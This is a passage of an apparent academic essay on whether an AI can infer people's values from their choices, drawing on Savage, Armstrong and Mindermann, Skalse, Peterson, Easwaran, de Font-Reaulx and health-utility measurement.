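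Other economists have tried to do without the convention. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, let utility vary with the event, accept that many probabilities then fit the same preferences, and offer an argument from economic theory for selecting one of them. Jacques Drèze found that choices can settle the matter when people can influence which state comes about. Suppose Ana's choices fit an account on which she gives success a probability of 0.5 if she does nothing and 0.8 if she exercises before the operation. A rival account has to multiply her utilities by some number $k_1$ in the state of success and $k_2$ in the state of failure, and divide the probabilities by the same numbers. The new probabilities must still add up to 1 in both cases:

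$$\frac{0.5}{k_1} + \frac{0.5}{k_2} = 1 \qquad \frac{0.8}{k_1} + \frac{0.2}{k_2} = 1$$

Only $k_1 = k_2 = 1$ satisfies both equations, so there is no rival account. Baccelli proves a general version for any finite number of states. But he has to assume that the rescaling is the same for every act and that every way of influencing the odds is equally burdensome for the person. The second assumption is false if Ana finds exercise tiring.

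Baccelli's own contribution is to show that the same reasoning can work for people who do not maximise expected utility. A very cautious person might have several probabilities in mind and judge each act by whichever makes it look worst. The probabilities then differ between acts, as they do when Ana exercises, and sometimes only one account fits. This helps extrapolation only to a limited extent. Baccelli points out that a set of probabilities derived this way seems to mix the person's beliefs with their dislike of uncertainty, and an AI would need to correct the beliefs without changing the dislike. For people who do maximise expected utility and cannot influence the state, he concludes that choices alone cannot solve the problem.

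### Numbers that need not describe the mind

Even if we accept Savage's convention, so that Ana's preferences yield one probability function and one utility function, these functions may not describe her beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that we could represent a cash machine as a human teller who never tires.

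In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. Savage's theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the injury, because it uses only his preferences.

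Suppose Holmes does not know that the plan he prefers would endanger Adler. An AI that extrapolated from the utilities derived from his preferences would correct his belief and switch to another plan. An AI that extrapolated from his actual desires would keep the plan and count the danger to Adler as a reason for it. Both methods look reasonable before the correction, because the first fits his choices well enough and the second fits his mind, but afterwards they give opposite advice.

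The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a related objection in 2000, that the same preferences can fit different rules for combining beliefs with desires. Suppose someone has a confidence of about 0.71 in each of two results that cannot both happen, and weights each outcome by the square of that confidence. The squares are both about 0.5, so this person chooses exactly like an expected utility maximiser who thinks the odds are even. Their confidences are not probabilities, though, because they add up to more than 1. An AI could still correct this person's beliefs if it converted the true odds to their scale, on which a chance of 0.9 is a confidence of about 0.95. The difference between this person and the expected utility maximiser would matter if the AI also worked out how they would reason after reflection, because this person might decide either that squaring was a mistake or that their confidences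 were mistaken.

A natural reply to the Holmes case is that it is impossible, because a desire that never influences choice is not a desire. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this adds a claim about psychology to the theorem. If the claim is empirical, they think the evidence is against it. Beliefs and desires interact with fear, anger and memory as well as with preference. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. People also give in to temptation when they know something else would be better for them. If the claim is not empirical, Meacham and Weisberg consider it uninteresting. We could define Ana's desires as whatever numbers fit her choices, but that definition would give us no reason to expect the numbers to predict what she would do if her beliefs were different.

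The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* gives a better reply, which is that if somebody chooses exactly as a person with certain beliefs and desires would, the best explanation is usually that they have those beliefs and desires. This seems right for most people, since injuries like Holmes's don't happen. But the inference relies on what we know about how minds normally work, as well as on the choices. It also works only as far as people obey the axioms, and the Allais lotteries suggest that many do not. Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that nothing in the theorems makes the derived probabilities match a person's degrees of belief, and he prefers to start from probabilities justified by their closeness to the truth.

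### Irrational people and the simplest explanation

Once we allow that people may choose badly, an AI has to learn two things from their behaviour: what they value, and how well they pursue it. The AI researchers Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour does not determine the answer. They call whatever turns a person's values into behaviour a planner. It includes the person's reasoning along with their biases and blunders. If $R$ is the person's reward function, $p$ the planner and $\pi$ everything the person would do in every situation, then

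$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so watching the person for longer would add nothing. The AI then has to split $\pi$ into a planner and a reward function. Any reward function will fit, because some planner can produce the same behaviour from it. For instance, the AI could suppose that Ana wants nothing and acts by rote.

The most troubling alternative reverses both a person's values (the reward function) and the way she acts on them (the planner). Suppose Ana is rational, and medication is worth 60 to her and surgery 50. She chooses medication. Now suppose that medication is worth −60 and surgery −50, and that she is anti-rational, always choosing whatever is worst by her own values. She again chooses medication. Her choices in other situations couldn't distinguish these accounts either, because the two reversals always cancel out.

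The accounts look very different to an AI that keeps her reward function and pursues it more competently than she does:

| Account of Ana | Planner | Reward function | What a competent AI would do with this reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sensible, with some biases | Realistic | $R$ | Bring about what she values |
| The reverse | Realistic planner reversed | $-R$ | Bring about what is worst for her |
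| Acts by rote | Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Never makes a mistake | Takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Have her act as she already does, mistakes included |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest account that fits Ana's behaviour does not single out the realistic one. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that contains Ana's planner and reward function can produce her behaviour by running the planner on the reward function, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour alone. The account on which she acts by rote and the one on which she never makes a mistake each need only that program and a few more instructions, so both are about as simple as an account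 can be. The reversed account is about as simple as the realistic one, because it adds only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is more complex than her behaviour alone, because it must also specify which of her acts are mistakes and how bad each one is. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their own social security numbers changed how much participants would pay for goods. A realistic account would have to specify how strong this bias is and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this part of the argument as a conjecture, since they have no exact definition of a realistic account. They also concede that the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest, but it is hard to see how anyone would choose that language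 without already knowing which account is realistic.

Choosing the wrong account could lead to very bad results. An AI's regret is the gap between what it achieves for a person and the best it could have achieved. Suppose the results it could bring about range from 0 to 100 on one account of Ana's values, and it brings about a result worth 70. Its regret is 30 if that account is correct, but 70 if the reversed account is correct, because the best result was then the one marked 0. The two figures always add to 100, so one of them is at least 50 whatever the AI does. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, however an AI acts, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the greatest regret it could have had.

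Watching people in more varied environments does not help with this problem, because the reversed Ana acts like the rational Ana in every environment. Asking her does not help either, because her answers are behaviour too, and the reversed Ana would also say that she was rational. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had shown that variety does help if a person always chooses optimally. An observer who sees such a person in environments with every possible set of consequences can work out the reward function, apart from its zero and unit.

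Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. We often agree about what a stranger wants and whether they are going about it foolishly. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, we must already share such assumptions, and we did not get them from observing behaviour alone.

Hardly anyone would object to an AI assuming that people mostly try to get what they value, and this assumption is enough to rule out the reversed account. Deciding which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes is much harder. If Ana refuses surgery because she dreads the anaesthetic, the dread may be a value that lowers the utility of surgery by 40 and that a good doctor should respect. Or it may be a bias that keeps her from the recovery she wants. Her choices are the same in both cases, but an AI that corrected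 for biases would operate only in the second. People judge such cases differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

### What remains open when the planner is known

Suppose designers agree on a planner and it is correct. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data would still leave open, even in unlimited supply. For each kind, they looked for the changes to a reward function that would leave the data exactly the same. Four kinds of change matter most:

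- Moving reward in time. Ana might get 20 points on entering hospital and lose them again on leaving. Her total for the whole stay is unchanged, apart from an adjustment because later rewards count for less.
- Moving reward between the possible results of an act. Recovery after surgery can be worth less and a failed operation more, as long as the average over the two stays the same.
- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
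- Changing the reward for steps that cannot happen, or that the person can never reach.

The following table shows which of these changes can't be detected. A noisily rational person is more likely to take better acts but sometimes takes worse ones. A history is a complete record of what a person did and what resulted.

| Data | Changes that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the best acts in every situation, from a perfectly rational person | Any change that leaves the same acts best |
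| How often a noisily rational person takes each act | Moving reward in time or between possible results |
| Noisy comparisons of any two parts of histories | Only changes to impossible steps |
| The same comparisons without noise | Changes to impossible steps, multiplying by a positive number, and in some environments more |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole histories | Some ways of moving reward in time, multiplying by a positive number, and changes to unreachable steps |

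Comparisons of parts of histories reveal the most because the judge sees what happened. Someone who compares a successful operation with a failed one is ranking the results, whereas Ana's refusal depends only on an average over the possible results. Noise adds information because people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how far apart the options are, which is also the idea behind the Bradley-Terry formula. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

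Much of this ambiguity is harmless if an AI only has to find the best acts in the environment where it learned. Most of these kinds of data are good enough for that. Comparisons without noise are an exception because they give only a ranking, which is not enough when outcomes are uncertain.

Different values for outcomes can fit the same preferences over acts but lead to different choices when the chances change. Suppose Ana thinks surgery has an even chance of working, and she values surgery at 50 and medication at 60. Her value for surgery fits a value of 100 for recovery through surgery and 0 for a failed operation. It also fits values of 60 and 40, since $0.5 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 40 = 50$. Once the AI corrects the chance to 0.9, surgery is worth 90 on the first set of values, and Ana should accept it. On the second set it is worth $0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 40 = 58$, and she should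 still refuse it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such answers can differ by any amount. For any act whose outcomes have different chances in the old and new environments, and for any number, some reward function fits all the old data and gives the act exactly that expected reward in the new environment. This holds even if the data include the exact expected total reward of every act in every situation. The researchers had in mind robots that learn in a simulation and then work in the real world, but correcting a person's belief has the same mathematical form, because it replaces the chances the person acted on with other chances.

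The proof assumes that the reward for a step can depend on where the step leads. Designers can avoid this ambiguity by letting the reward depend only on the situation and the act, but that is another assumption about what people value. More varied data also help. If the AI saw Ana make enough choices when she thought the chance of success was 0.7, it could work out separate values for recovery and for a failed operation. But it would have to know what she believed on each occasion, and inferring her beliefs from her bets requires an assumption about how much the prizes are worth to her in each state.

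All these results also assume that the AI has the right model of how people choose, and Skalse and colleagues accept that it seldom will. People are rarely perfectly rational, and they are rarely irrational in the way the noisy model describes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes mislead a program that assumes mistakes are random. Suppose an old map leads a commuter to take the slower of two buses nine times out of ten. A program that uses the Bradley-Terry formula will infer that the commuter values the slower bus more, by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2 points, and more observations will make it more certain of this.

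Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have since studied how sensitive inverse reinforcement learning is to errors in the model of behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both these errors and the ambiguity that remains when the model is correct. The two problems make each other worse for an AI that extrapolates. For example, if the AI gave the commuter an accurate map but kept the reward it had inferred, it would still recommend the slower bus.

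## The case for starting from utilities over outcomes

An AI that infers a commuter's values from their choices can wrongly conclude that they like slow buses when they are only using an old map. If the AI already knew that the commuter wanted to reach work quickly, it could combine that value with an accurate map and recommend the faster bus. Peterson's ex ante approach also starts with values and beliefs and derives acts from them. Peterson meant it for advising people, but part of his argument also applies to AI.

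### Why a ranking of acts gives no advice

Peterson argues in *An Introduction to Decision Theory* (2009) that the standard theories reverse input and output. Savage's theory requires a complete ranking of risky acts, including any act the person is considering, so people who want guidance would have to supply the ranking they hoped to get from the theory.

Peterson (2008), in *Nonbayesian Decision Theory*, holds that beliefs and desires should be reasons for acting, and that we should therefore not define probability and utility in terms of preferences. The utilities that Savage's theorem assigns to Ana only summarise her preferences, and Savage's followers do not claim that she prefers medication because of them.

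His example, which *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* quotes, is a forty-year-old woman who wants advice about whether to divorce her husband. Under the ex post approach, she should work out her preferences over a very large set of risky acts, including divorce, and check that they are consistent. If they are, she may do as she likes, whatever she believes and desires. Under the ex ante approach, she should put numbers on her desires and beliefs and choose the act with the highest expected utility.

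Suppose she values staying married at 50, being happy on her own at 80 and being lonely at 20, and thinks she would have a 60 per cent chance of being happy on her own. Divorce is then worth $0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 20 = 56$ to her, so the ex ante approach favours it. If she says she would rather stay, her preference is not a mistake on the ex post approach, as long as it is consistent with her other preferences. A different set of numbers will represent those preferences, and *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* explains that, on the orthodox view, those numbers are her utilities. On that view, a person with consistent preferences always maximises expected utility, so telling her to maximise it is not much help.

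The ex post approach can still show the woman that her preferences conflict, and it may fill some gaps in an incomplete ranking, though Peterson doubts that this is enough. But checking whether someone's preferences are consistent is different from helping them choose. A review of the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews treats these as separate roles for decision theory. A theory that guides action lets people work out the best available act from what they believe and desire.

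The ex ante approach, however, is only as good as the utilities it starts from. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post recalled that George Dantzig, a pioneer of mathematical optimisation, worked out an ideal diet that included 500 gallons of vinegar a day. The commenter's point was that expected utility theory does not detect values that are consistent but absurd. This applies to both Peterson's version and Savage's. If the woman badly overestimates how much she would mind being lonely, her error will carry through to the result.

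The premise about reasons matters more for an AI, which does not know anyone's ranking in advance. Numbers that merely fit Ana's refusal may give the wrong answer once the AI corrects her beliefs, as they did for Holmes after his injury.

### Four axioms for averaging

Putting utilities and probabilities first raises Okasha's question of why people should combine them by averaging. A familiar answer is that averaging works best in the long run. Over many independent choices, the total utility is very likely to be close to the total expected utility. But Ana will have her operation only once. Kenny Easwaran rejects the long-run answer in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. A series of choices can be good overall even though some of them are bad, and a finite series can always turn out badly. We can say only that this is unlikely, which brings back the question of how much an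 unlikely bad result should count.

Peterson (2004), in *From outcomes to acts*, gives a different answer, which does not assume independence or the sure-thing principle. Counts of his axioms differ. Muehlhauser's post mentions four, while a commenter who had read the 2004 paper counted six, numbered from zero, with the zeroth doing little more than setting up the problem. Peterson's textbook has a simpler version with four:

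- Certainty: if all the outcomes of an act have the same utility, the act has that utility too.
- Dominance: if one act has a better outcome than another in every state, it is the better act.
- Splitting: we can divide the states into equally probable ones without changing how good any act is.
- Compensation: if two states are equally probable, and we make the outcome in one of them slightly worse, some improvement in the other makes up for it. The improvement needed is the same however good or bad the outcomes were to begin with.

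Suppose an act depends on a coin toss. Let $t$ be a small loss of utility and $b$ the gain that makes up for it. We can apply the compensation axiom twice, taking the loss first from heads and then from tails:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Original act | $x$ | $y$ |
| Take $t$ from heads and add $b$ to tails | $x - t$ | $y + b$ |
| Then take $t$ from tails and add $b$ to heads | $x - t + b$ | $y + b - t$ |

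All three rows must be equally good. But if $b$ were larger than $t$, the last row would be better than the original whichever way the coin landed, so dominance would make it the better act. If $b$ were smaller, it would be worse either way. So $b$ equals $t$, and we can move utility point for point between equally probable states without making an act better or worse.

Ana's surgery has a true chance of success of 0.9. The splitting axiom lets us describe this as ten equally probable states, with an outcome worth 100 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth. We can move 10 points from each of the nine successful states to the tenth, a little at a time, until every state is worth 90. By the certainty axiom, surgery is then worth 90, which is its expected utility. The same procedure works for any act whose probabilities are fractions, and we can approximate other probabilities as closely as we like.

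A commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought the compensation axiom looked circular. Peterson wants to prove how to value an act with several possible outcomes. The certainty axiom covers only acts whose outcomes are all equally good, yet the compensation axiom already assumes that we can adjust unequal outcomes without changing the act's value.

The charge is too strong, because the axiom does not say how large the compensation must be. Peterson proves that it must equal the loss. But the axiom does assume that the amount never varies, and this excludes a cautious person. Suppose Ana gives the worse result of an even gamble twice as much weight as the better one. A gamble between 80 and 20 is then worth $\frac{1}{3} \times 80 + \frac{2}{3} \times 20 = 40$ to her, instead of 50. If we take a point from the 80, we have to add half a point to the 20 to compensate her, but if we take a point from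 the 20, we have to add two points to the 80. She can always be compensated, and the other three axioms allow her preferences. Only the assumption that the amount never varies excludes her, so anyone who thinks her caution is reasonable will reject that assumption.

The compensation axiom also excludes people whose values have an upper limit. If nothing could be better for Ana than full recovery, and an act gives her full recovery on both heads and tails, then no improvement on tails can make up for a loss on heads. By contrast, Peter Fishburn showed that the full version of Savage's theory, which covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes, implies that utilities have limits.

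Peterson (2002), in *An argument for the principle of maximizing expected utility*, breaks the expected utility rule down into smaller rules, some of which turn one description of a decision into another. He does not assume the sure-thing principle, but it follows from the expected utility rule. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome adds the same amount to both expected utilities and cannot affect which is higher. Peterson still claims to resolve Allais's paradox in a way not open to Savage. No fixed utilities for the sums of money fit the usual answers to Allais's problem, so his resolution presumably depends on redescribing the problem before calculating expected utilities.

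### Building up from dominance

Easwaran also takes probability and utility as given, but he builds up a person's preferences in stages. He begins with pairs of acts where one has a better outcome in every state. This settles very few cases, so he adds situations in which people ought to be indifferent. Each new kind of indifference settles more cases, because anyone who ought to prefer A to B, and to be indifferent between B and C, ought to prefer A to C.

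If a coin is fair, a prize that depends on heads is as good as the same prize depending on tails, because the two states are equally probable. Two acts can also be equally good because of a trade-off. This happens when one act is better than the other by a certain amount in some states and worse by the same amount in others, and the two groups of states are equally probable.

Ana's choice between treatments takes two trade-offs. The states are again equally probable, and surgery fails only in state 10:

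| Act | State 1 | State 2 | States 3–9 | State 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 100 | 100 | 100 each | 0 |
| Imaginary act | 70 | 65 | 100 each | 65 |
| Medication | 60 | 60 | 60 each | 60 |

We can turn surgery into the imaginary act by moving 30 points from state 1 to state 10, and then 35 points from state 2 to state 10. Ana should therefore be indifferent between the two. The imaginary act is better than medication in every state, so she should prefer surgery to medication.

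Nobody could perform the imaginary act, and Ana has probably never thought about anything like it. This counts against Savage's assumption that people have preferences about all such acts. Easwaran assumes only that people ought to have certain preferences. He proves that a later stage never reverses a preference from an earlier one. When outcomes and probabilities have numerical values, the finished theory agrees with the orthodox one about every act with a finite expected utility, and it can also compare many acts whose expected utility is infinite or undefined.

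Peterson aimed only to identify the best available option. Easwaran wants to rank the others as well, because some irrational choices are worse than others. An AI would need such a ranking whenever it could not bring about the best result. Easwaran's ranking may leave some options uncompared. In his example, a person might find life in the army far better than the priesthood in some ways and far worse in others, with no fact about which is better overall.

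The trade-off rule has the same role as Peterson's compensation axiom, and a cautious person would reject it for the same reason. But someone who thinks that caution is reasonable can replace Easwaran's trade-off rule and keep the rest of his theory, whereas a critic of Savage has to prove a new theorem from scratch. Easwaran wants to show that the view he calls naive can be made to work, and he does not claim to have refuted the orthodox view.

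Both philosophers need utilities that account for everything a person cares about in a result, including how it came about. Peterson does this by assigning utilities to pairs of an act and a state, so the utility of successful surgery can reflect Ana's dread of the operation.

### Where the utilities come from

Both theories explain what to do with utilities once we have them. Peterson accepts that it is reasonable to suspect that people have no numerical utilities in their heads, or at least no access to them. In his 2008 book, he proposes to get the numbers from people's uncertainty about their own choices. If you think there is a 2/3 chance that you will choose salmon and a 1/3 chance that you will choose tuna, then salmon has twice the utility of tuna for you. In general,

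$$\frac{u(x)}{u(y)} = \frac{P(x \text{ over } y)}{P(y \text{ over } x)}$$

where $P(x \text{ over } y)$ is the probability you give to choosing $x$ when $x$ and $y$ are the options. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $u$ in place of $e^r$, although Bradley and Terry used it for choices that people had actually made.

The method breaks down when people are certain. Nearly everyone knows that they would take \$30 over \$20, which would make \$30 infinitely better. The psychologist Duncan Luce had already pointed out this difficulty. Peterson's remedy is to compare each sum of money with something that leaves the person unsure. His example is a photo of his cat Carla, who died when he was fourteen. Setting the utility of the photo at 1 gives these results:

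| Sum offered instead of the photo | Chance of taking the money | Utility of the money |
|---|---|---|
| \$20 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| \$30 | 2/4 | 1 |
| \$40 | 3/4 | 3 |

A commenter on *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* applied the formula to \$20 and \$30. These amounts have utilities of 1/3 and 1, so the formula gives a probability of $\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1} = \frac{1}{4}$ of choosing \$20 over \$30. But the photo was introduced to handle people who are certain to take the \$30, for whom that probability is 0.

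Another commenter asked whether Peterson had ever claimed that one can work back from utilities to probabilities. The critic agreed that he had not, but said the problem remains. If you are 99 per cent sure that you would take \$30 over \$20, the formula makes \$30 worth 99 times as much as \$20, while the comparisons with the photo make it worth three times as much. The two methods agree only if the probability is exactly 3/4. Peterson avoids the conflict when you are certain of your choice, but only because the formula does not apply in that case.

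The other commenter then suggested separating the probabilities people start with from those they have after learning their own utilities. Once you learn that salmon is worth twice as much to you as tuna, you know you will choose it, so the probability rises from 2/3 to 1 and you can no longer use it to measure the ratio. On this account, the initial odds must be consistent with each other. If \$30 and the photo are evenly matched, and the odds are three to one that you would choose the photo over \$20, then the initial odds must also be three to one that you would choose \$30 over \$20. This does not conflict with your later being certain that you would choose \$30, because the odds describe what you expected before you learned your utilities.

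This makes the method consistent, but only by assuming that people start out with a one in four chance of choosing \$20 over \$30, and hardly anyone does. Whatever makes Peterson unsure about the photo, such as how sentimental he might feel on the day, affects his choice between the photo and either sum but not his choice between the two sums, so there is no reason to expect the odds to multiply as the formula requires.

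The utilities this method produces also depend on how well people know their own minds, not just on how much they value things. Suppose someone else also finds the photo and \$30 evenly matched, but puts the chance of choosing \$20 over the photo at 1/10 and of choosing \$40 over it at 9/10. The formula gives this person utilities of 1/9, 1 and 9, so \$40 is worth 81 times as much as \$20, compared with nine times as much in Peterson's example. Yet the two people may care equally about money and differ only in how sure they are about the photo. This difference also affects choices under risk. An even chance of \$20 or \$40 has an expected utility of 1.67 on Peterson's figures and 4.56 on the other person's, while a certain \$30 is worth 1 to both. On the ex ante approach, both should gamble, and the more self-aware person should pay far more for the chance.

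Even if the method worked, its data would be about choices. Peterson's 2004 paper takes preferences among outcomes as its input, but it measures how much someone prefers one outcome to another by how likely they are to choose it. Using outcomes avoids some of the difficulties with choices, because choosing salmon over tuna depends less on beliefs about the world than refusing surgery does. But the resulting utilities still summarize what a person would probably do. The ex ante approach needs a different account of what utilities are if it is to use evidence about values that doesn't consist of choices.

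### Preferences as states of mind

Franz Dietrich and Christian List offer such an account in mentalism, their view that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind. If they are right, choices are only one effect of these states, and Ana's ratings, remarks and moods could also be evidence about how much she values life on medication. On their view, a utility of 60 would describe Ana's psychology, even if a brain scan could help somebody estimate it. They do not think economists should talk about brain processes instead of preferences.

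If a preference is a judgement, a person may also have no preference between two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists think that rationality constrains only the judgements people actually hold, and does not require a view about every pair of options. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists ask only that a person could fill the gaps without breaking other requirements, such as transitivity. Ana may never have decided whether life on medication is better than a partial recovery. If someone made her choose, an observer who identifies preferences with choices would record a preference. A mentalist could say that she had none until then, and perhaps still has none. An AI that extrapolated from her choice would be treating a guess as a settled value.

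But mentalism makes averaging harder to justify. In *Decision theory notes*, a post about his draft textbook, Schwarz remarks that the plausibility of the expected utility rule depends greatly on whether we define utility by a person's welfare, define it by their dispositions to choose, or leave it undefined. Von Neumann and Morgenstern use gambles to decide which steps on the scale are equal, so their scale must fit the way an orderly person gambles. If Ana's utilities instead measure how strongly she desires things, the steps from 0 to 10 and from 90 to 100 may be equal in strength of desire, but she may still care more about the lower one when she faces a risk.

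Peterson's and Easwaran's arguments for averaging both depend on the claim that a point of utility gained in one state makes up for a point lost in an equally probable state. If utilities are strengths of desire, this is a claim about how people ought to treat risk, and a cautious person can deny it without being confused about what they want. An AI that learned Ana's utilities from her feelings might therefore also have to learn how cautious she is, and decide whether to respect her caution.

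### Values that explain other values

In machine learning, De Font-Reaulx (2025) makes a similar proposal in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, which treats values as psychological facts. He defines a value as a pair $\langle o, v \rangle$, where $o$ is an outcome and $v$ is a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. For Ana, one such pair is $\langle \text{life on medication}, 60 \rangle$. Because $v$ describes how people would judge an outcome, they can have values about things they have never considered.

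His main concern is that people care about many things their behaviour never reveals. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but has never had to run away from one. We can't observe behaviour for many outcomes, including new technologies and unprecedented disasters, and a more capable AI will affect more of them. Statistics can sometimes predict preferences people haven't shown, as when a music service predicts that someone will like a band they have never heard. But these predictions rely on past records, which don't exist for an event that has never happened.

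De Font-Reaulx argues that we can infer values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom either, since it would threaten the cousin's health. People value many things because they expect them to lead to something else they value, so an observer who knows a person's basic values and their picture of the world can work out many of the rest. He gives a formula:

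$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

$V(o)$ is the total value of outcome $o$ to the person, $r(o)$ is how much they value $o$ for its own sake, and the $x_i$ are other outcomes that $o$ makes more or less likely. The impact of $o$ on $x_i$ is the probability of $x_i$ if $o$ comes about minus its probability if $o$ does not.

In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she does not want flu. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her chance of flu from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. The impact of vaccination is then $-5 - (-15) = 10$. If her dislike of needles makes $r$ −12, the total value of vaccination is −2 and she will decline it. An AI that knew only this total could not tell what might change her mind. If it also knew the utilities, the probabilities and $r$, it could predict that she would accept in an epidemic that raised her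 risk without the vaccine to 30 per cent, since the impact would be 25 and the total 13.

De Font-Reaulx thinks inverse reinforcement learning tends to hide this structure. A program that observes Miriam getting vaccinated may infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. Its estimate then merges $r$ with $V$, and it cannot infer that she wants to avoid flu. It would still try to get her vaccinated if flu disappeared.

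Because of this structure, outcome utilities can also depend on beliefs. Being vaccinated is an outcome, but its value to Miriam depends on what she thinks vaccines do. Ana's 60 for life on medication may likewise include a belief that the drug will keep working for decades. If that belief is wrong, an AI that corrected her odds for surgery but left the 60 alone would correct only one of her mistakes. To separate her values from her beliefs completely, it would have to trace each number back to things she values for their own sake, or describe outcomes in enough detail that she has nothing left to be wrong about.

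The proposal still needs some values to start from, and de Font-Reaulx expects an AI to get many of them from behaviour. In his example, Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf, either because he wants anchovies or because he thinks the can contains tuna. An AI with prior information that Ben hates anchovies can infer that he made a mistake. But that prior information is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say no amount of behaviour can replace. Reasoning from one value to another can also add ambiguity. For example, Miriam might have got vaccinated to protect a grandparent or to keep her job. The method seems most reliable for outcomes that threaten almost everything people care about, such as large disasters. It helps less when two basic values conflict, because their relative weights do not follow from anything more basic.

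De Font-Reaulx ends with the example of a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe that it hardly affects their health. His formula can be used to calculate what smoking would be worth to them if their beliefs were accurate, by keeping the value they place on health, correcting the probabilities and recalculating the impact. He leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke, as they now want, or act on the corrected value.

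## How far utilities over outcomes can be measured

De Font-Reaulx can calculate what smoking would be worth to a well-informed smoker only if he has a number for how much the smoker values health. Peterson would derive such a number from people's uncertainty about their own choices. Other researchers have tried to get it from ratings of outcomes, answers to questions about happiness, and brain measurements. The numbers these methods produce describe different things. Researchers have used "utility" to mean how Ana will feel after ten years on medication, how she expects to feel, how strongly she wants that life, and how she would judge it after careful thought, all of which may differ.

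### Putting a number on an illness

Health services have to compare treatments for very different illnesses, so health economists put numbers on how good or bad it is to live with a condition. They usually place full health at the top of the scale and death at the bottom, here 100 and 0, and find the position of a condition in one of three ways:

- Rating scale: the person marks a point on a line between death and full health.
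- Standard gamble: the person considers a gamble like Ana's imaginary pill, but with immediate death as the worst result. The value of the condition is the chance of full health at which they can't choose between the condition and the gamble.
- Time trade-off: the person says how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period with the condition. If 12 healthy years are as good as 20 years with the condition, its value is 12/20, or 60 on the scale.

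People give different answers for the same condition. The standard gamble usually produces the highest values and the rating scale the lowest, with the time trade-off in between. One reason is that each method also picks up something other than the value of the condition. Suppose Ana wants life on medication 60 per cent as much as full health, and would mark it at 60 on a rating scale. Suppose too that she is cautious, and gives the worse result of a gamble twice as much weight as its probability alone would justify. Her answer to the standard gamble is then the chance $p$ for which

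$$\frac{p}{p + 2(1-p)} = 0.6$$

which is 0.75, so the standard gamble puts medication at 75. Now suppose that she also cares half as much about a year in the second decade from now as about a year in the first. Twenty years on medication are then worth $0.6 \times (10 + 5) = 9$ healthy years to her, and the time trade-off puts medication at 9/20, or 45.

Other influences can push the answers in different directions. Many people are reluctant to give up any years of life, which raises their time trade-off values, and ratings of a condition can depend on which other conditions are listed. An AI could correct for Ana's caution and impatience if it knew how strong they were, but it would have to learn this from more of her choices. The standard gamble and the time trade-off are themselves choices between imaginary options, so only the rating scale provides evidence that doesn't consist of choices.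 The other two still have an advantage over watching Ana refuse surgery, because the questioner states what each option leads to, so her beliefs about surgery don't affect her answer.

Answers also depend on the life the respondent already has. Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021), in *Better the devil you know*, asked 4,000 members of the public in Britain and the United States to make trade-offs between happiness and physical health. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy lives, and healthier people were more likely to choose the healthy ones. Perhaps people understand the value of what they have better than others do, or perhaps they just favour what is familiar. An AI extrapolating Ana's values would need to know which explanation is right, because the first implies that her view of health before she fell ill contains information she might since have lost, and the second implies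 that it contains a bias.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

Some economists and psychologists would rather measure how people's lives go than ask them to value imaginary illnesses. *Preferences as fairness judgments*, a review of ways to elicit preferences, traces this approach to Jeremy Bentham and to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who defined a person's happiness as the degree of their enjoyment added up over time.

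The psychologist Daniel Kahneman revived this idea and, with Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin, gave economists a vocabulary for it in 1997. Decision utility is the value that an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, moment by moment, while it lasts:

$$U_{\text{experienced}} = \int_0^T h(t)\,dt$$

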